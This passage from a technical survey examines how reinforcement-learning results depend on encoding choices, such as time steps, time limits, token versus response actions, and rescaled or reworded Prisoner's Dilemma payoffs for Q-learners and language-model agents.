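where A(s, a) is the action's advantage per second. Suppose V(s) is 10 and two actions differ by 2 in A. At ten steps per second, their Q-values differ by 0.2. At 1,000 steps per second, they differ by 0.002. A network with errors of about 0.01 can rank the actions correctly in the first case but not in the second.

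Epsilon-greedy exploration fails too, because random actions cancel out. An agent that moves at one metre per second and chooses left or right at random every δ seconds is typically about √δ metres from its starting point after one second. This distance is 32 centimetres for δ = 0.1 and 3 centimetres for δ = 0.001.

To address this, Tallec and colleagues learn V and A as separate functions, with learning rates proportional to δ. For exploration, they use random noise that changes gradually in physical time, however short the step. They compared this method with DDPG in five control tasks, using five runs per setting and adjusting DDPG's discount factor to the time step. Their method was fairly robust in three tasks and not clearly robust in HalfCheetah, while the CartPole results were too noisy to interpret. With shorter steps, DDPG's performance fell in two tasks and became more variable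 in a third.

They did not test PPO or other policy-gradient methods. These methods do not rank actions by Q-value, but shorter steps still divide the credit for a reward among more actions. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) notes that researchers have used action repetition to reduce the variance of policy gradients. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) explains that the shrinking differences in Q remain a problem for newer value-based methods.

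The time step can also matter after training, but the evidence is mixed. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the step used in testing had little effect on trained policies. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), agents in all three scenarios stayed further from their targets as the step grew. A plausible reason is that a controller makes fewer corrections when steps are long, which matters more in some tasks than in others. Changing the step therefore generally produces only an approximately equivalent environment, even with the right discount.

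### Time limits

Programs often end an episode after a fixed number of steps. This limit can be part of the task or just a way to give the learner fresh starting states. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two cases need different corrections.

When the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to observe how much time remains. In one of their examples, the agent can wait in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, after which every further step gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that observes only "A" or "B" cannot follow this policy, because the best action in A depends on the time remaining. Adding the remaining time to the state makes the environment an MDP again.

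When the limit exists only for training, the learner should not treat it as the end of the task. Normally the update target is r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and only r if the episode has ended. Suppose an agent in a task without end receives 1 per step and stays in the same state. With γ = 0.99, the state is worth 100. If the program stops every 100 steps and the learner treats each stop as a real ending, one target in 100 leaves out the future. The learned value then settles at

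1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

The fix is to keep the term γv(s′) when time runs out and drop it only when the task itself ends. This gives exactly the same targets as the task without a time limit, although v is still an estimate and the agent may never visit states that take longer than the limit to reach.

Pardo and colleagues compared the options in a small grid with three-step episodes, a goal worth 50, another worth 20 in the opposite corner, and a penalty of 1 per move. The standard Q-learning agent always headed for the closest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. The agent that received the remaining time as an input stayed put if both goals were out of reach. The agent trained with the correction for unlimited tasks always headed for the goal worth 50.

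They also tested PPO with ten seeds per task. Adding the remaining time improved performance and stability on several of 19 simulated control tasks. In an endless task of pushing a cube to a series of targets, agents trained on 50-step episodes with the correction reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than standard PPO agents did. A simulated hopping robot also kept going far beyond the length of its training episodes. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from the same correction, especially in Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents often reach the time limit.

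### One response or many tokens

A language model writes a response as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A programmer can treat each token as an action or the whole response as one action. For the token-level version, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far and gives the reward at the last token, without discounting. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that in the whole-response version, a task with a single response has only one decision.

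The two versions are an extreme case of splitting a move. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

A ∇ ln π(y | x) = Σ A ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The left side is the policy-gradient update for the whole response with advantage A, and the right side is the sum of the updates for its tokens. They are identical if every token has the same advantage A and there is no discount. The starting probabilities also need no correction, because the model generates the same text in both versions.

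Common additions to the algorithm break the identity. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a correct answer of 500 tokens is worth about 1/56 as much as a correct answer of 100 tokens. The effect of PPO's limit on policy changes also depends on whether an action is a token or a whole response. The limit typically removes the incentive to raise an action's probability once the new probability exceeds 1.2 times the old one. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, no token reaches the limit, but the whole response becomes 7.3 times as likely, which is far above it.

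The algorithms also assign credit differently. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) explains that PPO uses a learned value function to give each token its own advantage, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same one. For agents that take several turns, *VAGEN* (2025) assigns credit to both turns and tokens. It computes an advantage for each turn, assigns it to the turn's last token and passes it back through the earlier tokens with a separate discount factor.

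Different responses can also be copies of one action. A web agent might write the same click in two formats, and *TOAST* (2026) deliberately trains robot policies on several token sequences for the same movement. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) prove that such copies are harmless if training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and all strings that execute the same action have the same rewards, consequences and discount. Training on whole responses then reduces exactly to choosing among the executed actions, where each action's reference probability is the sum of the reference probabilities of its strings. A plain entropy bonus would instead favour actions that can be written in many ways.

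*WebOperator* (2025) describes a web agent that merges equivalent proposed actions before choosing one. In its example, two versions of one action score 0.4 each and a different action scores 0.5, so the merged action wins with 0.8. Adding the scores is right if they are probabilities of proposing an action, but wrong if they are expected rewards, because having two ways to write a click does not double its expected reward.

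Mu and colleagues also tested changing the number of decisions. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to complete simple web tasks with one click per decision, and then added actions that execute two clicks at once. Each two-click action leads to the same page as the two single clicks, but it uses one of the agent's ten decisions instead of two and incurs one step of discounting instead of two. This slightly raised the best attainable return, including the penalty for diverging from the reference model, from 0.438 to 0.450, so the encodings are not exactly equivalent.

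The trained model's success rate nevertheless fell from 85.05% to 72.90% when it received the new actions without further training. After 1,024 more updates with the new actions, it reached 88.17%, while a copy trained for as many more updates with single clicks reached 83.37%. The researchers tested all versions on the same 576 held-out tasks. Their confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs, so the size of the final gap is less certain than that of the initial drop.

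## Learning algorithms in re-encoded Prisoner's Dilemmas

Most of the examples so far had a single learner in an environment with fixed rules. In a game, a new encoding can change how every player learns, and each player's behaviour then changes what the others experience. Stanton and colleagues experimented in this setting with four encodings of one game.

### Fourteen algorithms, four encodings

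Stanton and colleagues tested fourteen basic reinforcement-learning algorithms on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each run, two copies of one algorithm played each other. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the learning rate α and the discount factor γ, and for each one recorded how often the players reached the joint outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD. These 100 sets of frequencies form the algorithm's behavioural profile in one encoding. Testing the fourteen algorithms in four encodings produced 56 profiles.

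The profiles varied significantly across the four encodings, both as a whole and for individual outcomes. An algorithm that responds only to what the encodings have in common should have nearly the same profile in all four. Because the algorithms trained separately in each encoding, the variation is training-time sensitivity. In a doctoral thesis, *Cooperative intent*, Stanton (2024) also reports that basic algorithms are sensitive to isomorphic changes in their input.

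The researchers infer that the encodings may differ in their "induced reachable space". This seems to be the set of behaviours a learner can reach from its starting point, given the experience the encoding generates. Two encodings could then have the same best policies even though a learner finds them in only one. The researchers conclude that changing the rewards in ways that preserve a game's structure may introduce "algorithmic bias". Here they seem to mean a systematic tendency towards some outcomes, such as mutual defection, that comes from how a programmer wrote the rewards. The term usually refers to unfair treatment of groups of people.

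Whether this follows depends on what the four encodings share. The paper's abstract calls them isomorphic and theoretically equivalent, but it doesn't give the four payoff matrices or results for individual algorithms. Its reference to reward signals suggests that the payoffs differ, not just the action names. The changes could be affine or merely order-preserving, and the explanation is different in each case.

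### Payoffs with the same ranking

Isomorphism as defined earlier requires identical rewards, but some game theorists use the word more loosely. In *Isomorphic Transition from Cooperative to Defective Versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leśniak (2013) calls two games isomorphic if a strictly increasing function turns each player's payoffs in one game into that player's payoffs in the other. All Prisoner's Dilemmas are isomorphic in this sense because they rank each player's payoffs in the same order.

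Stanton's thesis also works with games defined only by the ranking of their payoffs. In its last set of experiments, an agent tries to identify which game it is playing and can narrow the answer down to one in twelve. It is therefore plausible, though not certain, that the experiment with fourteen algorithms changed the payoffs in ways that preserved their order.

Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Leśniak points out that this ranking does not determine whether T + S is more or less than 2R. If it is more, two players earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

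His second example is a market in which two firms choose how much to produce. If they jointly produce the monopoly quantity, their total profit is the same however they divide production. Squaring every profit preserves each firm's ranking of the outcomes, but the total payoff is then twice as high when one firm produces everything as when the firms split production equally. With square roots instead of squares, the total is higher under the equal split.

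An affine change multiplies all gaps between payoffs by the same factor. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 have gaps of 2, 2 and 1, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 have gaps of 1, 1 and 1. Both sets are standard for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no affine change turns one into the other.

This matters in the repeated game. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, a player who always cooperates earns R/(1 − γ). A player who alternates, starting with a defection, earns (T + γS)/(1 − γ²), and a player who always defects earns T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good as both alternatives if

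γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) and γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two lower bounds on γ are 2/3 and 1/2, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when γ is at least 2/3. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both bounds are 1/2.

At γ = 0.6, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worth 7.5 in both encodings. Alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 7.8 with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but only about 7.2 with 4, 3, 2 and 1. A learner that finds the best policy against this opponent will therefore alternate in the first encoding and cooperate in the second.

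A tit-for-tat equilibrium is also fragile. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players copy each other's last moves and take turns exploiting each other forever. A player who forgives the defection earns more if 2R > T + S and γ is high enough. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, examined which policies cannot be improved on in this way. In their model, two learners take turns finding the best reply to each other's current policy, and each policy depends only on the last round.

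They solved the Bellman equations for all sixteen deterministic policies of this kind. Only three can be a shared resting point over a range of discount factors: always defecting, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players took the same action in the previous round, and otherwise defects. It is a resting point if γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

These formulas give the following minimum values of γ. The value for tit-for-tat is the equilibrium threshold derived above, because tit-for-tat is a resting point only at isolated values of γ.

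| T, R, P, S | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | never |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | never |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | never | 0.67 | never |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Doubling all the payoffs doesn't change the equilibria, as expected of an affine change. The other rows have the same ranking of payoffs but different equilibria. For example, raising R from 3 to 4 makes win-stay, lose-shift a possible end point of learning.

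All these thresholds assume that the learners observe the previous round. Learners without memory can sustain only mutual defection, so the order-preserving changes in the table do not alter which policies are in equilibrium, though they do affect how the agents learn.

### Affine changes in self-play

If the four encodings differ only by affine changes, they have the same equilibria at every γ. Any systematic difference between the profiles must then come from the learning process. As shown earlier, shifting the rewards acts like changing the initial values, and scaling them acts like changing the softmax temperature. Both effects can be stronger in self-play.

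How the two actions are numbered can determine whether two identical Q-learners cooperate or defect in every round. This happens with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 if the learners do not observe the previous round, start with all Q-values at zero, never explore and have a discount factor of 0. Because their Q-values are tied at the start, both choose whichever action the program lists first. If that is cooperation, both receive 3, which raises their Q-values for cooperation above zero, so they keep cooperating. If it is defection, both receive 1 and keep defecting for the same reason.

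Subtracting 5 from every payoff gives 0, −2, −4 and −5. Because the learners are identical, they always act alike and experience only CC, which pays −2, and DD, which pays −4. An action's estimate falls whenever they try it, so they switch back and forth between the two actions until the estimate for defection drops below −2. From then on they cooperate, whichever action comes first in the program.

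Against an opponent who always cooperates, the same shift helped a learner discover defection. Here it leads to permanent cooperation, because neither learner ever defects while the other cooperates. The initial values change in the same way in both cases, but the effect depends on how the other player responds.

Exploration can break this lockstep by making the learners act differently. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) studies learners that are not told what game they are playing and do not observe their competitors' actions or payoffs. It finds that a little randomness or asymmetry, such as in how an algorithm breaks ties, may not prevent lasting cooperation. The learners can cooperate without discovering threats or punishments.

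The effect of scaling payoffs is clearest in a model of softmax learners without memory. In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018) describe average learning with equations that move each player towards actions with higher payoffs, while the temperature pushes the player towards random choice. In this model also, multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant has the same effect as dividing the temperature by that constant, except on the speed of learning.

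For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players cooperate with probability x. Defecting then pays 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x more than cooperating. At temperature τ, the model comes to rest where

x = 1/(1 + exp((1 + x)/τ)).

At τ = 1, each player cooperates about 23% of the time. Multiplying all payoffs by 0.1 while leaving τ at 1 raises this to 46%. The frequency of mutual cooperation (CC) rises from 5% to 21%, and the frequency of mutual defection (DD) falls from 60% to 29%. Changing the payoffs to 4, 3, 2 and 1 raises each player's cooperation rate only to 27%. For these learners, an affine change, which preserves everything about the task, has a larger effect than a change that preserves only the order of the payoffs.

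Yang and colleagues note that the model's dynamics also stay the same if a constant is added to all the payoffs a player can get against one particular action of the opponent. For example, subtracting 5 from the payoffs against cooperation changes the payoffs for CC, CD, DC and DD from 3, 0, 5 and 1 to −2, 0, 0 and 1. Defection still has the same advantage over cooperation, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both players, so there is no dilemma. This change matters in the repeated game, but learners that follow the model would behave identically with either set of payoffs.

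Ostrovski and van Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, similarly found that learners can behave the same way in two games but do better relative to equilibrium in one than in the other. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies of actions. Games that differ only by such constants and a positive factor produce the same behaviour. But for any game whose only equilibrium requires players to mix all their actions, there is an equivalent game in which fictitious play earns both players more than the equilibrium does. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not in this class.

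The averaged model leaves out some effects of ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the estimated value of the action a player has just taken. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, cite work showing that updating this way can link two learners' estimates, so that the learners periodically cooperate even without memory.

### Why two learners can amplify a small difference

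When two agents learn together, a small change in one agent's behaviour changes the other's rewards. The other agent may then change its own behaviour in a way that reinforces the original change. Whether this leads to a different end point depends on how many stable end points there are.

Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, mapped the possibilities for games with two players and two actions. They used a general model of learning that includes several well-known algorithms as special cases. If the players respond weakly to payoffs or forget quickly, they end up choosing almost at random. If they respond strongly, the result depends on the game:

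- In games that players can solve by ruling out inferior actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning converges to a single point near the equilibrium.
- In coordination games, where each player wants to match the other, there are several stable end points.
- In games like Matching Pennies, where one player wants to match and the other does not, behaviour commonly cycles or becomes chaotic.

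Changing the payoffs of a one-round game without changing their order keeps the game in the same class, because the classes depend only on comparisons between payoffs. Scaling the payoffs can still change the outcome by making the players respond more or less strongly. In Matching Pennies, large enough payoffs can make the players cycle instead of converging.

According to this taxonomy, two learners in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma should not be very sensitive to their starting points, but memory changes this. Suppose each player chooses either grim trigger or always defecting for a whole repeated game with γ = 0.6. With per-round payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the row player's total payoffs are as follows.

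| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best reply to always defecting is always defecting. Choosing between the two policies is therefore a coordination game, although each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Grim trigger is the better choice if the other player uses it with probability greater than 1/2.

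With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the table's entries become 7.5, 4, 7 and 5, and the required probability rises to 2/3. Suppose both learners start by using grim trigger 60% of the time. In the first encoding, grim trigger is worth 0.2 more than always defecting, so both use it more often, which increases its advantage until they always cooperate. In the second, it is worth 0.1 less, so both use it less often and end up never cooperating.

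This example also shows that no single threshold ranks the encodings. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium at the same γ in both. Tit-for-tat becomes an equilibrium at a lower γ with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but learners choosing between grim trigger and defection are more likely to cooperate with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

A purely affine change can also decide which equilibrium the players reach. Yang and colleagues give an example with two actions per player. If both choose their first action, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 2. If both choose their second action, the first gets 5 and the second gets 4. Otherwise, both get nothing. With temperatures of about 1 for the first player and 2 for the second, they can settle into a state where the first player chooses the first action only 5% of the time.

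If the first player's temperature rises far enough, this state disappears and the pair moves to the other equilibrium. When the temperature returns to 1, the players do not go back, and the first player now takes the first action 99.7% of the time. Because temperature and payoff scale are interchangeable in the model, temporarily scaling down the first player's payoffs would have the same lasting effect.

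Halving the first player's payoffs is enough to remove the first state. Solving the equations for this game shows that the state exists only while that player's temperature is below about 1.51, and halving the payoffs is equivalent to a temperature of 2. A pair that starts in that state would then end up with the first player taking the first action about 94% of the time.

### Shaping and the choice of equilibrium

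Potential-based shaping has the same problem in games. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium, whether one agent or all agents receive the bonuses. The single-agent proof carries over because each agent faces an ordinary MDP when the others' policies are fixed. They also extended Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values to several independent learners.

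For a single Q-learner that explores enough, the starting Q-table affects only how long it takes to find the best policy. With several learners, the starting tables can also affect which equilibrium they find. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a game where the first agent starts by choosing between a safe option, which gives both agents 9, and a risky one. If it chooses the risky option, each agent then chooses a or b, and both get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't.

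The game has three equilibria in which neither agent randomizes: both take the safe option, both play a, or both play b. If the agents match with probability q, the risky option yields 20q − 10 on average, so it beats the safe option only if q is above 0.95. After a few mismatches, an agent has good reason to avoid the risky option, and then neither agent gets the practice it needs to coordinate.

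The researchers trained pairs of epsilon-greedy Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. The good potential was 5 at the start, 10 after choosing the risky option and 15 after matching. The bad potential was the same, except that it was 15 after a mismatch instead of after matching. All other states had a potential of 0. The discount factor was 1, so the bonuses in every complete episode add up to −5 under both potentials.

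| Training rewards | Pairs that learned to match |
|---|---|
| No shaping | 72% |
| Good potential | 100% |
| Bad potential | about 0% |

With the bad potential, the agents settled on the safe option after about 10,000 episodes. They did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. Without shaping, behaviour took about 29,000 episodes to settle. After 2,000 episodes, pairs trained with the good potential were more likely to match than unshaped pairs were at any point.

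Other agents received bonuses that did not come from a potential. They got 10 for choosing the risky option and another 30 for mismatching. An episode with a mismatch then gave a total reward of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe option, and the agents learned to mismatch. These bonuses changed the equilibria, whereas the potentials changed only which of the existing equilibria the agents reached.

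Devlin and Kudenko also cite a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Babes and colleagues, in which shaping one agent's rewards led both agents to policies with a higher average reward. Changing only one player's encoding may therefore also change what the other player learns.

### Cooperation rates under different payoffs

Kasberger and colleagues directly tested how payoffs affect Q-learners that remember the previous round. They fixed three payoffs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and set R to 32, 40 or 48. These changes preserve the order of the payoffs, since R always lies between P and T. They combined each value of R with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95.

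For each combination, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of learners. Training ended when neither learner's policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. They then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds without further learning. In the main version, α was 0.15, and exploration declined at a rate that would give each table entry about 20 random visits.

Cooperation generally rose with R and γ, from none in the least favourable conditions to at most 60%. The one exception was at R = 48, where cooperation fell when γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95. At γ = 0.75, the learners never cooperated when R was 32 and cooperated only 0.35% of the time when R was 40. People playing for money under the second of these conditions cooperated about 60% of the time.

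Cooperative equilibria exist at R = 40, so a lack of them does not explain the low rate. Usui and Ueda's formulas give a threshold for γ of 0.4 for grim trigger and 0.67 for win-stay, lose-shift, so both are equilibria at γ = 0.75. Grim trigger also beats always defecting if the opponent plays grim trigger with a probability above 27%. The learners nevertheless ended up defecting, so knowing which equilibria exist and how likely the opponent must be to play a cooperative strategy for it to beat defecting is not enough to predict the outcome of Q-learning.

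The initial values may have an effect. The learners' tables started at 6/(1 − γ) plus a small random number. This is below 12/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the lowest payoff forever, so the start was pessimistic. Kasberger and colleagues report that their main results did not change when they tried other initial values.

Longer exploration changed the cooperation rate substantially, in a direction that depended on the payoffs. The researchers compared the main version with one that explored much longer, making about 1,000 random visits per entry. At γ = 0.95, longer exploration lowered the cooperation rate by 30 percentage points for R = 32 and raised it by 29 points for R = 40. An experiment with only one exploration setting could therefore greatly overstate or understate the effect of the payoffs.

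The learned policies also show a limitation of behavioural profiles. Some pairs learned a policy of cooperating only after both had defected, so they alternated between CC and DD. Their average profile is 50% CC and 50% DD, the same as if half the pairs always cooperated and half always defected. Two encodings could therefore produce agents that behave this differently but have the same average profile.

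The policies also depended on how learners were paired during training. Two learners that stayed together throughout hardly ever learned grim trigger. When the researchers repeatedly paired learners with new partners from a larger group, grim trigger became common and no learners adopted the policy of cooperating only after mutual defection.

How a programmer represents the agents can affect cooperation as much as the payoffs do. Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006), in *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*, trained populations with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and alters the more successful agents. They represented the agents in several ways, including neural networks, lookup tables and finite-state machines. Cooperation ranged from 0% to over 90%, depending on the representation.

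This experiment changed the agents, so it is not a test of equivalent environments. It does support the more general idea that a representation can make some behaviours easier to reach than others. The researchers compared agents with different internal structures by using fingerprints, which describe a strategy by how it plays. Fingerprints can distinguish strategies that happen to produce the same average outcome frequencies. *A fingerprint comparison of different Prisoner's Dilemma payoff matrices* (Ashlock, Kim and Ashlock, 2010) used them to study how the choice of payoffs matters.

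### Testing the reachable-space explanation

The two identical greedy learners show that an encoding can change which behaviours are reachable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and defection listed first, they can never reach mutual cooperation, but after subtracting 5 from every payoff, they always do. This happens only if neither learner explores. If both keep exploring, they will eventually experience all four outcomes under any payoffs. The encoding then affects how soon and how often they reach a behaviour, so "likely" describes these behaviours more accurately than "reachable".

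Outcome frequencies alone cannot establish that the reachable space is the cause, because what the learners did also depends on which policies are in equilibrium. If Stanton and colleagues used order-preserving changes that were not affine, some of the variation may be a correct response to different incentives. In that case, an algorithm with identical profiles in all four encodings might have failed to learn something relevant. If the changes were affine, the incentives were the same, and "bias" describes the variation better.

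Their grid of learning rates and discount factors could help to separate these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern:

- If the encodings differ only in scale, epsilon-greedy Q-learners that start from zeros should have the same profile in all of them. Softmax learners should differ until the experimenter adjusts the temperature.
- If they differ by a constant b, the equivalent change in initial values, b/(1 − γ), is 1.1b at γ = 0.1 and 10b at γ = 0.9, so the profiles should tend to differ more at high discount factors. The differences should also tend to shrink as α rises, because the learners then forget their initial values sooner.
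- If the gaps between payoffs change, differences should remain after both corrections. For learners that remember the last round, a comparison of 5, 3, 1, 0 with 4, 3, 2, 1 should pay particular attention to discount factors between 1/2 and 2/3, where the best reply to tit-for-tat differs.

The profiles also give a check on random variation, because CD and DC should be equally common on average when two copies of an algorithm play a symmetric game under the same conditions. A gap between them within one encoding must come from chance or from code that treats the two players differently, for example by always updating one first. If two encodings differ by no more than this gap, the difference is weak evidence that the encoding matters.

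## Language-model agents given the same task in other words

A tabular Q-learner identifies an action only by its position in a table, so renaming the action from "Option B" to "cooperate" doesn't affect its calculations. A language model calculates its next action from the text of its prompt, after pretraining on a huge amount of text in which such words had meanings. Replacing "Option B" with "cooperate" in the prompt changes the model's input and may change the probability it gives the action, even though the action has the same effect.

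The earlier proof for Q-learning required the starting tables to match after translation. A pretrained model doesn't meet this condition, because it is like a learner whose table already holds one value for an action called "cooperate" and another for the same action called "17". In this respect it resembles the people who played Dubey and colleagues' re-textured games more than it resembles the algorithm that learned those games from scratch.

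Numbers can have associations too. A Q-learner receives a reward of 0.6 as a quantity, whereas a language model receives the characters "0.6" and must infer the quantity from them. Multiplying all payoffs by ten therefore changes the text of the model's input, just as substituting a new word does.

Most experiments on this subject measure test-time sensitivity. The model may adapt during a game, since the prompt lists the earlier rounds, but its weights stay the same. Fewer experiments measure training-time sensitivity; Mu and colleagues' comparison of one-click and two-click actions is one example.

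### Payoffs multiplied by a constant

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are penalties that each player should keep low.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other player picks A, the row player's penalty is 6 for picking A and 10 for picking B. If the other player picks B, the penalties are 0 and 2. A is therefore defection and B is cooperation. The researchers multiplied all penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10, wrote the prompts in English and Vietnamese, and told each agent to be cooperative or selfish. They ran 40 games per setting with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

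Relative to the scale, the players received the highest total penalties at 0.1, while the results at 1 and 10 were similar. But the three models, all from 2024, behaved differently. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large tended to do the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger experiment with newer models, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). They ran 10,000 games across five languages and ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, and in each game a model played a copy of itself. The prompt specified that the game would last ten rounds, so defecting in every round is the only equilibrium outcome at every scale. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rate across the ten scales.

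| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Ten noisy averages will differ even if scale has no effect, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how often chance alone produced as wide a gap between the highest and lowest averages. For Claude, only a handful of shuffles did, and for the other four models none did. The models were therefore sensitive at test time to a change that leaves every incentive intact. Three of the five models are small, fast versions, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

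Most of the change happened at scales of 1 and below, and its direction varied between models. GPT and Grok cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Averaging hides much of this variation, since the average cooperation rate of all five models varied by only 15 percentage points while Grok's varied by 64. Each model's sensitivity to scale also differed by a factor of about two between languages, and four of the five were most sensitive in English.

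Han and colleagues point out that theory predicts scale will make no difference only if the agent's whole utility is the stated penalty and its choices do not depend on how the number looks. An agent with another fixed concern can change its choices with scale and still be consistent. Suppose an agent counts betraying a cooperative partner as 3 extra points of penalty, and expects its partner to cooperate. Its total penalty is then 3 for defecting and 2 times the scale for cooperating. The agent cooperates at scale 1 and defects at scale 10, just as larger rewards outweigh a fixed entropy bonus. Such a concern cannot by itself explain the results for GPT and Grok, which moved in the opposite direction.

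At scales of 0.1 and below, all five models cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona than when it gave them a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona, the effect disappeared for GPT, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more under the selfish one. Qwen's cooperation rate was 91 percentage points higher under the selfish persona at the small scales and 68 points higher at the larger ones.

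One possible reason is that the models read the penalties in the payoff table as rewards. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but A and B would trade places. B would earn a player more whatever the other player did, while both players would earn more from choosing A (6 each) than from choosing B (2 each). A "cooperative" model would then pick A, which the researchers would record as defection, and a "selfish" one would pick B, which they would record as cooperation. Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku had made this mistake in Vietnamese at scale 0.1. In the newer study, the Arabic and Chinese prompts could cause the same mistake, because they list penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward.

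Han and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The possible causes they suggest include that payoffs below 1 are rare, that the models' tokenisers split them differently, and that companies train their models differently after pretraining. If misreading plays a part, some of the apparent sensitivity to stakes is a failure to understand the game.

### One payoff table, two stories

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give a formal definition of rewording a game. Let u₁ and u₂ be the players' payoff functions. A framing is payoff-equivalent to the game if there are one-to-one maps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ from the original actions to the reworded ones such that, for both players i and every pair of actions,

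uᵢ′(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂),

where u′ gives the payoffs in the reworded version. For a game with a single round, this is the isomorphism condition from the start. It covers the actions and the payoffs, and leaves the story around them free.

They score a model's robustness from 0 to 1 by comparing how often it picks each action under different framings. The score is

R = 1 − D/ln 2,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that cannot exceed ln 2. With more than two framings, D is the largest divergence between any pair. A score of 1 means that the framing made no difference, and 0 means that the model always chose one action under one framing and never under the other.

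The paper only reanalyses an experiment by Lorè and Heydari with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, using cooperation rates read off the published charts. One framing of the task describes a business meeting between chief executives, and the other describes a conversation between friends aiming for compromise. Each rate comes from 300 trials.

| Model | Game | Business | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% | 32% |
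| GPT-4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 99% |
| LLaMa-2 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Snowdrift | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Stag Hunt | 82% | 100% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these rates give GPT-4 a robustness of about 0.05 and GPT-3.5 about 0.93. GPT-3.5's higher score does not mean it played better. Robustness does not measure competence, since a model that ignored the game completely would score 1.

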